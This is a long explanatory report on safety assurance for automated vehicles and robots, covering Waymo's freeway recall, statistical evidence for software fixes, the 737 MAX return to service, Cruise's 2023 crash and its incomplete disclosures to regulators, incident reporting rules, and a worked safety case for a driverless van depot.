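Waymo made the June decision itself. In the US recall system, a manufacturer reports a defect and its remedy, and NHTSA can investigate if the remedy looks inadequate. NHTSA's letter about the spring recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), requires eight quarterly reports, then three annual ones. It did not require Waymo to get approval before returning its cars to freeways.

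In California, the DMV now decides whether Waymo's robotaxis can return to freeways. Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department will review the corrective measures and keep the restriction in place if it finds remaining deficiencies. It has not given a timeline.

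A company knows more than a regulator, because it has the sensor data and the people who wrote the software. It can also decide faster, and can restrict a fleet overnight. But it loses money every day the fleet is suspended, and the people who judge the new fix may be the ones who approved the last one. A regulator has less reason to hurry and can refuse to let the fleet return. But it depends on the company for nearly all of its evidence, and its authority may cover only part of the fleet. For example, California's restriction doesn't apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, where Waymo paused voluntarily and could decide for itself when to resume.

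The DMV's condition covers more than the construction-zone defect, which is reasonable because the car on Interstate 280 had a different problem. But "other roadway situations" is open-ended, and the department has not published how many closures the cars must pass or at what rate. The DMV and Waymo will have to turn the condition into testable claims, such as that a car stays out of a closed lane when some of the cones have fallen over. It would be better to agree on these claims before the tests, because afterward Waymo will have results to defend.

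### How many clean miles are enough

After a fix, the most natural evidence is a period without the failure. If entries happen independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without an entry, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about

r = 3/n

Showing fewer than one entry per million miles therefore takes 3 million miles without an entry. A fleet that drives 100,000 freeway miles a day would need a month. If one entry occurs, the limit becomes about 4.7/n, and the fleet needs 4.7 million miles in all. If the operator changes the software in response, it also needs to justify counting the miles that the old version drove.

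Even one entry per million miles may be too many, since this fleet would then have one every ten days.

Miles driven where there are no road works are weak evidence, like a robot's hours in an empty warehouse, so it is better to count the closures that cars encounter. By the same formula, the operator needs 3,000 encounters without an entry to show that cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000. The operator should report how many of those encounters were at night, in rain, or with cones out of place.

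### When failures come in groups

The formula assumes that one entry doesn't make another more likely. Waymo's 13 spring entries broke this assumption. They fell on only three dates, with one, five and seven cars, whereas 13 independent entries would almost certainly have fallen on more dates. The entries probably clustered because cars with the same software reached the same or similar closures and made the same mistake.

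It makes more sense to treat each group as one event. After n clean miles, 3/n is then the upper limit on the rate of groups. The spring groups averaged 13/3, or about 4.3 cars, so the limit on the rate of entries is

3/n × 13/3 = 13/n

On this basis, the operator needs about 13 million miles without an entry to show a rate below one per million miles, over four times as many as before. This figure is rough because three groups are too few to give a reliable average size, and a single group of 20 cars would raise it a lot.

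Successes come in groups too. If 200 cars pass the same well-lit closure in one night, the log records 200 successes, but the operator has learned how the cars handle only one closure.

Waymo's summer may show that a clean period can be misleading. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June, and the press accounts of the November filing mention no entry before 1 October, 14 weeks later. Then there were 11 in 40 days. More freeway driving may explain part of the increase, because service returned gradually and the cars probably drove few freeway miles at first. The accounts may also leave out earlier entries. But anyone who checked the record at the end of September could easily have concluded that the June fix had worked.

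### Using evidence from before the release

Before its cars return to service, an operator may have found the cause of the defect, replayed the old failures and tested the fix on a closed track. Bayesian methods combine confidence from this work with the failure-free miles that follow. But a standard Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can honestly supply that.

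Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London developed for safety-critical software, needs much less. The assessor might state only a confidence θ that the fix works well, meaning that the failure rate is at most some low value ε. The method then assumes whatever is least favourable to the operator and consistent with that statement. If the fix works well, the rate is exactly ε. If it doesn't, the rate is just above the acceptable limit b, because a defect that barely exceeds the limit is the hardest to expose by driving. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

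θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn))

If the limit b is one entry per million miles and ε is a tenth of b, the number of clean miles needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on θ.

| Confidence in the fix before release (θ) | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |

Good engineering before the release can therefore replace a great deal of driving. But the assessor has to justify θ, and should take the operator's history into account. Waymo's April measures, its June software and its update of 6 November were each followed by further entries. An assessor who would have set θ at 90% for the June fix should start well below that for the next one, which would then require several million more miles. The method also still assumes independence, so groups of failures weaken its result in the same way.

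### What simulation and staged release add

Varying the conditions costs far less in simulation than on the road. Engineers can take the Burlingame closure, move the cones, change the light, add a lorry that hides the first sign, and run the new software through 10,000 versions. But these are all versions of one closure, so they won't test the software against an arrangement that nobody thought to build, even if that arrangement causes the next failure.

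Running the old software through the 13 spring entries tests whether a simulator can be trusted. If the software enters the closed lane in all 13, the simulator reproduces whatever caused the failures. If it does so in only six, the simulator lacks something that mattered on the road, and a pass by the new software is weak evidence. Even if the new software passes all 13, that supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that it handles at least 79% of such cases, again assuming the cases are independent.

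In a staged release, the operator returns its vehicles to the suspended activity a few at a time. It might begin with specialists behind the wheel, continue with empty cars, then carry passengers in one city before opening the whole network. Sataua reports that Waymo was still testing on freeways with specialists in November. In such tests the specialist should take over before the car enters a closure, so engineers have to replay each takeover to learn what the car would have done.

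Small stages catch only common faults. If the software enters a closure once every 200,000 miles, there is a 90% chance that it won't enter one during a 20,000-mile stage. The stage would have to last 600,000 miles to have a 95% chance of at least one entry. It also has to expose the vehicles to closures. Road crews often close freeway lanes at night, so a cautious first stage that runs only in daylight may miss most of them.

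The main benefit of a small stage is that it limits the harm if the fix does not work. Suppose that, with the full fleet running, a car reaches a certain road closure every two minutes, and staff need 12 minutes to notice that the first car has driven in and to block that stretch of road for the others. About six more cars will drive in during that time. With a tenth as many cars on the road, probably one or none will. Blocking the road automatically within a minute of the first entry would limit the harm nearly as well with the whole fleet running, and an operator could test the automatic block any night by sending a false entry report from one car.

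### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known case of a regulator controlling a fleet's return to service is the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, had killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor led a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

After the first crash, the FAA kept the aircraft flying and sent pilots instructions for handling the fault while Boeing worked on new software. That December, the agency estimated that the unmodified design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The second crash came three months later. An interim measure that relies on people reacting correctly needs evidence as much as the final fix does, and there was very little evidence that pilots would react correctly to this fault.

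The FAA then grounded the fleet for 20 months, and the return to service addressed each claim the warehouse operator had to support. The specific cause was that MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. The new version compares two sensors, switches off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees, and activates only once for each event. Pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The review also found problems outside MCAS, and Boeing had to separate some wiring that could have moved the tail if it short-circuited.

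For each aircraft, the airline had to install the software, test the sensors and fly it once without passengers. Pilots had to train in a simulator, which Boeing had earlier argued was unnecessary. Crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tested the new procedures, and an expert panel that included NASA and the US Air Force reviewed the design. The Canadian and European authorities did their own reviews and approved the aircraft only in January 2021. Canada added a procedure for silencing a loud stall warning that could distract pilots when it was false.

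Confidence in the modified 737 MAX came mostly from understanding the cause of the defect, which was possible because engineers could specify exactly when MCAS would activate. Flight hours without a failure played a small part. The FAA's certification flights took three days, whereas airliner designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from any one cause. By the 3/n formula, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. An operator of driverless cars has to rely more on testing, despite its statistical limits, because nobody can list every arrangement of cones, signs and lorries that a car may meet.

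The type of defect also affects how long a return takes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft. Mechanics could see whether the bolts were in place, so the FAA could release the aircraft one by one after inspection, starting about three weeks later. The long review of 2020 had given no assurance about the panel, which had nothing to do with MCAS.

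### The cost of staying stopped

When an airliner is grounded, its passengers can usually take another that is about as safe, but a robotaxi's passengers may end up with a human driver, which Waymo argues is more dangerous. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company counts 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, according to Sataua. It counts 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. If these numbers hold on freeways, people will be injured because of a suspension that lasts months, though nobody will trace their injuries to it.

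Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles, and the suspension moves 2 million miles a month from robotaxis to human drivers. With Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, the suspension would cause about 1.6 extra injury crashes a month, or about 20 a year. There were about eight autumn entries a month. If one entry in 100 hit somebody, resuming service would cause about one injury crash a year and prevent about 20, and the suspension would look like a mistake.

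But nobody knows whether only one entry in 100 would lead to a collision. Waymo reports no collisions in the 11 autumn entries, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to 24% per entry. At that rate, eight entries a month would cause about two collisions, more than the service prevents. The available evidence isn't enough to distinguish a 1% rate from a 24% rate, which is a good reason to settle the specific hazard before relying on the average.

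The average has other weaknesses here. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles probably come from city streets. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so a years-long record may not describe the current system. He also thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. That is a view about what the public will accept, and someone who only wants fewer injuries could reasonably reject it.

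A known fault that brings cars into closed construction zones also endangers people who aren't riding in them. A construction worker behind a line of cones gets no benefit from a passenger's quicker ride to the airport and has no say in whether the car enters the closure. A low crash rate for passengers doesn't compensate that worker for the risk from the fault.

A narrower suspension can reduce the harm on both sides. Waymo's cars still provide more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, and some passengers who would have taken the freeway now make a longer trip in the same car. Waymo could propose returning first to stretches of freeway where the road authority confirms every evening that no work is planned. But the April measures relied on knowing about closures in advance, and crews also close lanes at short notice after a crash. The proposal would need a fast, tested way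 to notify the cars of those closures, and evidence of what a car does when the notice doesn't arrive.

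## Telling the people affected

Construction workers can watch out for self-driving cars that don't respond to cones only if someone has warned them. A machine's operator usually learns of a fault before anyone else, so the operator has to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail.

### What each audience needs

Suppose a delivery robot's battery starts to smoke outside a café. People at the nearest tables have seconds to move. The fire crew needs to know within minutes where the robot is and how to cut its power. Other companies that use the same robot need a warning before they charge theirs that night. A regulator needs enough detail over the next few days to judge whether the whole model is unsafe.

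| Audience | When | What they need in order to act | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystanders and occupants | Seconds | Whether to move away or stay put, and whether the machine may move | Sound, lights, speech, a screen |
| Emergency services | Minutes | The exact place, whether anyone is trapped, whether autonomy is off, how to cut the power | A staffed telephone line and a voice link on the machine |
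| Regulators | Hours or days | What the machine did before, during and after the event, and whether others share the fault | A call, then a written report with the data |
| Injured people and their families | As soon as they are able to talk | What the machine did, which records exist and how to get them | A named person, then a letter |
| Customers and other operators | Before they next use the machine | Whether to stop using it, or what to do differently | A direct message that asks for a reply |
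| The public | Days | What happened, what has changed and what is still unknown | A dated public notice, with corrections |

Spoken warnings have to be short. At 150 words a minute, a 40-word announcement takes 16 seconds, while "Move away. The battery may burn" takes less than three. The robot should store the message on board in case the network is down, and add a flashing light and text for people who can't hear or understand the spoken warning.

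The right instruction also depends on the circumstances of the stop. Passengers in a car that has stopped in a motorway lane may be safer staying inside with their seat belts on, but if the car is filling with smoke they have to get out. If the software can't determine which instruction applies, a person has to speak to them promptly.

Firefighters usually hear about a machine from a dispatcher, who heard about it from a caller, and details get lost on the way. An operator whose machine detects a fire or collision should therefore call the dispatcher directly and first say whether the machine can still move.

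Injured people often learn the least about what happened. Someone who lost consciousness, for example, may not know what the machine did. An operator can tell them without admitting legal fault, but the reporting rules described below don't require operators to do so, because they cover only reports to authorities.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

After a crash in San Francisco in 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise contacted its regulators within hours but failed to tell them the most important fact. The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with California's utilities commission along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

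At about 9:29 p.m., a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise car hit her at about 18.6 mph 2.9 seconds later. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid her, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either.

The car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath. Just before the impact, only her raised leg was in view of the laser scanners, so the software estimated that she was beside the car and classified the crash as a side collision. The car was designed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from recognising this.

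The car set off again less than a tenth of a second after stopping. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) before a mismatch between its wheel speeds triggered a final stop. Exponent said an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

A tenth of a second was too short for any warning to help, so the woman's safety depended entirely on the software. Communication mattered more during the rescue. At 9:37 p.m. a remote assistant in Arizona began speaking through the car to first responders, who repeatedly asked for it to stay parked. They had to be sure it wouldn't move while the woman was still under it.

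### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

| Time | Event on the night of 2 October and on 3 October |
|---|---|
| By about 9:45 p.m. | Cruise contractors reach the scene. One takes photographs that include a trail of blood along the car's path. |
| 12:16 a.m. | Press staff, unaware of the dragging, draft a statement that the car came to a complete stop immediately after the impact. |
| 2:14 a.m. | The full 45-second video becomes available, but nobody receives an alert. |
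| 3:45 a.m. | An engineering director tells a channel with 77 members that the car appears to have moved with the woman underneath. |
| 6:00 and 6:45 a.m. | The crisis team, then the senior leaders, discuss the dragging. |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs NHTSA. |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs the California DMV. |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video. |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its first written crash report with NHTSA and leaves out the dragging. |
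| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials watch the full video and ask about the dragging. |

Notes from preparing for the NHTSA briefing describe the car's second movement as the "biggest issue". Staff drafted an answer in case anyone asked about it, but planned to play the video without pointing out the movement. During the briefing, the presenter's home internet connection kept failing. He paused the video after the first impact to take questions and never resumed it. The officials left without hearing that the car had moved again.

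The DMV says the video it saw an hour later ended at the car's first stop. Several Cruise employees remember playing all of it, one agrees with the DMV, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. But nobody from Cruise described the dragging, so even if the whole video played, the officials had to spot it themselves on a picture that kept freezing.

The connection worked at the afternoon meeting with the city. Officials had the video replayed up to six times. They asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath and got a direct answer. The DMV eventually learned of the dragging from another agency and did not receive its own copy of the full video until 13 October.

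Cruise's written reports to NHTSA could have corrected the omission. The form called for details from before, during and after the crash, but some staff thought it covered only the collision itself. A paralegal filed the second report, on 10 October according to Quinn Emanuel and 11 October according to NHTSA. He had asked colleagues for news of the incident and of the woman's condition. One replied that there was none, meaning news of her condition, but the paralegal thought the reply covered the incident too. No lawyer checked the report. Cruise described the dragging to NHTSA in its recall report of 2 November, but added it to the crash report only the next day, after its parent company, General Motors, pressed it to do so.

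Cruise gave reporters a false account. Its staff were still giving them the "complete stop" statement on the afternoon of 3 October, hours after senior leaders had discussed the dragging, and were also sharing a video that ended before the dragging began. The statement stayed in the press team's prepared text until 13 October.

### Why disclosure failed

In the report Cruise commissioned, Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude and a misunderstanding of what a company owes its regulators. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. More than 200 people joined the company's virtual crisis room, but no one was in charge of disclosure. Different teams briefed different agencies, and some employees first saw the full video while they were briefing officials.

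The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day and played it for the city, which would make little sense if the company were trying to hide it from the DMV. But staff had an explanation of the dragging ready and didn't offer it, and two interviewees reported second-hand that a participant was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators.

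Ten months later, in November 2024, Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence an NHTSA investigation. The charge was providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more charitable conclusion, at least for the written reports. Both accounts support a rule for other operators that a named person must tell each authority the most serious known fact in plain words, whether or not anyone asks.

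### The suspension and the penalties

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It objected to the car's behaviour and to Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement, which it said had made it harder to judge the cars' safety in time. On 3 October Cruise's own safety and engineering teams had asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, and two executives decided against it. The DMV could have made its own decision that day if it had known what Cruise knew, but the other cars ran for three more weeks with the same flaw.

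To get its permits back, Cruise had to show what it had changed in the cars and explain why it had not shared complete data at first. It paused its driverless service everywhere on 27 October and recalled 950 driving systems in November.

Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and accepted two years of closer supervision. It had to report every 90 days on its operations, software updates, safety measurements and traffic violations, including observed violations that were never cited. The criminal case ended in a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise also offered the utilities commission $75,000 to settle a complaint that the company had withheld the full facts for 15 days.

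### Reporting duties and deadlines

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US standing general order, serious crashes | A death, a trip to hospital, a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployment or, for automated driving systems, a tow | 5 calendar days |
| US standing general order, lesser crashes | Property damage in a crash of a car with an automated driving system | The 15th of the next month |
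| California's 2026 rules | System failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and other operating data | Monthly or quarterly, plus incident details when the DMV asks |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

Cruise had one day to file its first report to NHTSA and ten days to update it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, replaced both deadlines with a single five-day deadline for serious crashes. NHTSA still treated this version as the latest in a 2026 filing. The order applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, and it covers driver-assistance systems as well as driverless cars.

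The five days begin when the company receives notice of a crash, and an unverified claim in a news story or a lawsuit counts as notice. A company that doesn't have all the facts must report those it has. Companies have much longer to update a report. If a company learns something important on 1 October, it has until 15 November to add it. The order separately asks companies to contact NHTSA about errors as soon as possible. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

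The order covers only crashes on public roads. A car that drives into a closed lane, or past a stopped school bus, doesn't trigger a report if it hits nothing. The order also doesn't cover a warehouse robot that injures a worker, but US employers must separately report a worker's death to OSHA within 8 hours and a hospital admission within 24.

California's rules of April 2026 fill some of these gaps. According to the California DMV, they expand collision reporting and collect data on immobilised vehicles, which matters to cities whose streets those vehicles block. In 2023 Cruise sent the DMV no written description of the crash on the state's collision form, because it understood the form to apply only to cars on a testing permit. In its reasons for the rules, the DMV explains that it can now also request information about particular incidents. Police can now notify the manufacturer when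 one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

In the EU, the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national authority once it establishes a probable link between the system and the harm. The deadlines in the table are the latest permitted dates. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Before telling the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect an inquiry into the cause. A hospital whose care robot injures a patient must inform the provider immediately.

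These duties depend on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so in practice they begin when those rules take effect, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system. Until then, an operator in Europe has to rely on product safety and workplace law, or write its own deadlines into contracts.

### People whom a recall doesn't reach

When a carmaker recalls privately owned cars in the United States, each owner receives a letter. In two recall reports, one on school buses and one on freeway construction zones, Waymo told NHTSA that no such letters were needed because it owns all the affected vehicles, so the procedure required no letters to anyone.

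This follows the logic of the law, because a recall letter is mainly meant to get the owner to have the car repaired, and Waymo can repair its own cars without one. But the letter also warns the person most likely to be in the car, and a robotaxi's riders don't get it because they don't own the car. Road workers and children near a school bus never received recall letters about other people's cars either, but in a robotaxi recall nobody outside the company gets one. The recall reports are public, but a road crew's foreman is unlikely to have read them.

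The school-bus recall also came too late to warn anyone about the original error. Waymo filed the report more than three weeks after it had finished installing the fix. The Austin school district already knew of the problem from its own observations. With earlier notice, a district elsewhere could have told its bus drivers in October to wait until any Waymo had clearly stopped and stayed stopped before letting children cross.

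Public authorities can be slow too. California restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November 2026, but the order became public only on 17 November, according to Potter. The restriction could protect people in California even if they didn't know about it, but it did not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin. For six days, riders and road crews in those cities had no official word that a regulator considered the cars an imminent hazard on freeways. The DMV could have published a two-line notice on the first day and its full reasons later.

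An operator can close most of this gap voluntarily by identifying and notifying the people a defect puts at risk, whether or not they own the machine. It can show riders a warning before they book an affected route. It can reach road crews through the authority that approves lane closures, and children through their school districts. It should be selective about whom it notifies, because people who receive notices about every software fault will stop reading them. A useful test is whether the recipient could act on the notice.

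### Early notice or accurate notice

Suppose 50 warehouses use the same robot, and one of the robots starts by itself and crushes a worker's foot. The manufacturer needs 12 days to find the cause. If the fault occurs once every four days across all the sites, waiting for an explanation means about three more unexpected starts. Within two hours, the manufacturer could tell every site that a robot started by itself, that the cause is unknown, and that staff should disconnect the battery before going near one. If the fault turns out to affect only one site, the other 49 will have lost a minute or so each time someone approached a robot.

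The case for waiting is stronger if the notice could prompt people to do something dangerous or hard to undo. An operator shouldn't tell passengers to get out on a motorway because of an unconfirmed fault, or name a member of the public as the cause of a crash before checking the video.

Early accounts are often wrong, and both the fire department and Cruise made errors after the Cruise crash. The fire department's first statement didn't mention the Nissan, and Cruise had good reason to correct that. Cruise's "complete stop" statement was an honest mistake when staff drafted it at 12:16 a.m. The serious failure was that they kept using it after they knew it was wrong. Haste doesn't explain the flaws in Cruise's first report to NHTSA, which it filed almost eleven hours after the engineering director's message.

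An early notice should separate what the operator knows from what it doesn't, and give the time of the next update. The operator also needs a list of everyone who received the notice, so that a correction reaches the same people.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Cruise had a legitimate privacy concern, because its video showed a badly injured woman. One contractor was told to hand in his phone instead of posting his pictures in the usual channel, and he believed this was to protect her. But privacy is a much stronger reason to withhold images than to withhold a description of what happened. The sentence "The car stopped, then moved another 20 feet with her underneath" does not name or show her. An operator can give regulators the full video in confidence and give the public a written description.

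Trade secrets call for a similar distinction. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items in a crash report: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. In the narrative, the company must mark the exact words it wants to keep secret. NHTSA still reads those words, but the public version omits them. Cruise should have described the dragging in the narrative.

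What a machine did in a public street is rarely secret, since anyone there could have seen it, but how its software tracks objects may be. A company can protect those technical details and still disclose what happened, as the published version of Exponent's analysis shows. It redacts technical details of Cruise's system but still explains why the car moved off again.

### Evidence that a notification process works

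In a timed drill, the clock should start at the simulated event and stop when the recipient has enough information to act. Drills should be unannounced and held at night, with the usual manager unreachable. Cruise had a written plan for major incidents, but one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned it because it took too much manual work. A drill could have revealed this problem, and also that a crash video could be ready for more than four hours before anyone knew. Twenty drills in a row without a late notice would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the process meets its deadline at least 86% of the time.

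The operator also needs to confirm that people received the message. Suppose it sends a warning to 40 shift supervisors, and each has a 95% chance of reading it within an hour. On average two won't, and the chance that all 40 will is about 13%. If the operator then telephones everyone who hasn't replied and reaches 90% of them, the chance that all 40 know rises to about 82%. The safety case should say what the operator will do about a site it can't contact, such as stop the robots there remotely.

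People can receive a notice without understanding it. After a briefing, the operator can ask the recipient to repeat the main facts, the way pilots repeat instructions from air traffic control. If someone from Cruise had asked the NHTSA officials what the car did after it hit the woman, the misunderstanding would probably have come out during the briefing.

Corrections are good evidence too. If one early report in five contains an error, the chance that 20 reports contain none is only about 1%, so an operator that has filed 20 and corrected none probably isn't checking them. The operator should record how long each correction took after any employee first knew of the error, and whether it reached everyone who had the original.

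Finally, someone who didn't write the reports should compare a random sample of them with the raw video and logs. When Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports to NHTSA, it found four more that needed extra detail about the incident and the driving system's part in it. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior engineer or safety officer and a regulatory lawyer approve every report. Their review would probably have caught the paralegal's mistake if the engineer had watched the whole video.

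## A worked operational safety case for an automated vehicle depot

An operator's claims about stopping, recovery, restart and notice have to be consistent with one another, and a single radio failure at a parcel depot can test all of them within a minute. Delivery drivers spend part of each shift moving vans between the drop-off lane, the wash, the charger and the loading dock. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) analyses a design that moves the vans without drivers. Laser scanners and cameras cover the whole depot, and a central server plans each van's path and sends it by radio ten times a second. Each van also has a short-range radar and camera that can trigger emergency braking. A similar system operates in four BMW factories.

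The study follows ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, which grades safety requirements from A (least demanding) to D. Requirements below A need only ordinary quality management. Pandey and colleagues list eight hazards, such as lost radio contact and failed brakes, and derive six safety goals. Three reach grade C when vans drive at 10 to 25 mph and people can walk anywhere. No goal exceeds A when vans drive below 10 mph and access to the lanes is restricted, so they recommend starting under those conditions.

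The study is a design analysis without test results, and it has little on recovery, repair or notice of failures. A complete safety case therefore needs further assumptions.

| Subject | From the study | Assumed for this example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | At most 15 mph in the depot | 40 vans, each making six trips a day |
| Van's own sensors | Range of 10 metres | 0.3 seconds from detection to braking |
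| Braking | No rate given | 3 metres per second squared for a loaded van on a wet yard |
| Emergency stop | Each button stops all vans within 10 metres, and the operator can stop any van from a dashboard | 0.5 seconds from pressing to braking |
| Lost radio contact | The van stops if contact is lost for more than 3 seconds | One radio access point can fail while others work |
| Power failure | The server keeps a record of the last 10 seconds and resumes from it | Outages can last several minutes |
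| People | Drivers check vans in and out with an app | Cleaners, mechanics and visitors don't have the app |

### The 10-metre stop radius

By the stopping-distance formula, a van travelling at 15 mph (6.7 metres per second) needs 10.8 metres to stop after it receives a stop order. A van 10 metres from the button when someone presses it would therefore pass the button before stopping. A van 11 metres away would get no order and could reach the button in under two seconds.

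The person in danger may also be walking towards the van and be some distance from the colleague who presses the button. The table shows which people a 10-metre radius protects, on the generous assumption that the system also stops any van that reaches the circle later.

| Speed | Van travels | Person walks meanwhile | Who is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 10.8 m | 4.4 m | Nobody |
| 10 mph | 5.6 m | 3.2 m | People within about 1 m of the button |
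| 5 mph | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | People within about 6 m of the button |

So a 10-metre radius is too small at either of the higher speeds. When vans travel at 10 mph, protecting someone 10 metres from the button would take a radius of about 19 metres. Letting every button stop every van is simpler, and a driverless van that stops in a yard rarely endangers anyone. The main drawback is lost time.

Like any emergency stop, the button only supplements other safeguards, in this case the van's own sensors. At 15 mph, a van needs 13.6 metres to stop for someone walking towards it, but its sensors reach only 10 metres. At 10 mph, it needs 7.5 metres. The safety case below therefore limits vans to 10 mph and uses a whole-yard stop.

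### The claims

The context for all the claims is a yard without ice, vans driving at up to 10 mph, and a fence and gates that keep people on foot out of the lanes.

| Claim | Threshold | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** when a van or the guidance system fails, nobody in the yard faces an unacceptable risk from the first fault until normal work resumes | Fewer than one near miss per 10,000 trips | Depot director |
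| **Stopping:** every van stops before it reaches a person | Standstill within 6 metres of a stop order or the last valid radio message | Safety engineer |
| **Recovery and repair:** staff can isolate and move a stopped van safely, and it stays out of use until someone has removed the fault | A blocked fire lane is clear within 10 minutes, and every repair has a personal lock | Maintenance lead |
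| **Restart:** vans move only when the lanes are clear and the server's record matches the yard | Every van is within 0.3 metres of its recorded position, on a scan less than a second old | Yard supervisor |
| **Notice:** everyone who has to act on the failure learns of it in time | Alarm within 2 seconds, software supplier informed within an hour | Duty manager |

The top claim rests on the four lower claims and an argument that together they are enough. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, calls for such steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that the upper claim must be true if the lower ones are. This requires a "side claim" that the four lower claims cover every way in which a failure could hurt someone. The strongest defeater is a hazard that nobody listed. All eight hazards in the depot study end with a van hitting a pedestrian,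 so a battery fire at the charger is missing. Field data can't settle the top claim before opening day, because 30,000 trips without a near miss would take about four months.

**Stopping.** The safety engineer stages 300 stops with a loaded van on a wet yard. Some are triggered by a button, some by a dummy that appears in the lane, and some by disconnecting the radio. The strongest defeater is that the stop order travels over the same radio link as the van's path. In the study's fastest scenario, the emergency stop has grade C and the radio link has the lower grade A, but the stop can't be more reliable than the link that carries the order.

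**Recovery and repair.** Timed drills and video of randomly chosen repairs provide the evidence. The strongest defeater is that a second van, still in radio contact, could drive into the people working on the first. SUCCESS Project Team (2020), a study of an automated Volvo quarry, identified the same danger to rescuers who enter a site before someone has switched off the machines, and warned that workers may find it hard to tell what state a machine is in.

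To test the restart procedure, staff must find a dummy hidden among the vans in 59 consecutive trials. In a second test, they push a van to a new place during a power cut, and the server must detect the change before any van starts driving. The strongest defeater is that the server's 10-second record is five minutes old after a five-minute outage, so somebody who was outside the gate when the power failed could be anywhere in the yard.

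The evidence for the notice claim comes from unannounced drills. The strongest defeater is that the app reaches only drivers, and its listed functions are to authenticate them and tell them which van to collect. So the depot needs a siren and lights with their own power supply.

These thresholds are judgements the operator has to defend. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied Assurance 2.0 to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, notes that the framework leaves specific thresholds to practitioners.

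### Communication fails while a driver is in the yard

Suppose a driver has handed in her van and goes back for her phone through a gate someone has propped open. The nearest radio access point fails as a van approaches at 10 mph.

| Seconds without contact | Van with the study's 3-second limit | Van with a 0.5-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Has driven 2.2 m on its last path | Starts to brake |
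| 2.0 | Has driven 8.9 m and continues | Stands still after 5.6 m |
| 3.0 | Starts to brake after 13.4 m | Stands still |
| 4.5 | Stands still after 16.7 m | Stands still |

A van at 15 mph covers 20 metres in 3 seconds, then needs another 7.5 metres to brake. Pandey and colleagues justify the 3-second limit by wrongly calculating that the van covers only 10 metres, the range of its sensors, in that time.

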